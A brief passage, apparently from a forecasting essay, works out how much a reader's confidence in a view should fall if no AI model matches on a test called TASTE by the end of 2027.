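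Results could provide some evidence by the end of 2027. If a first match on *TASTE* were equally likely at any time in the two years, not seeing one by then would lower a reader's confidence in the view that a match would support from 50% to about 43%. The drop should be smaller if models are more likely to succeed late in the period, and confidence should not drop if nobody has run the test.
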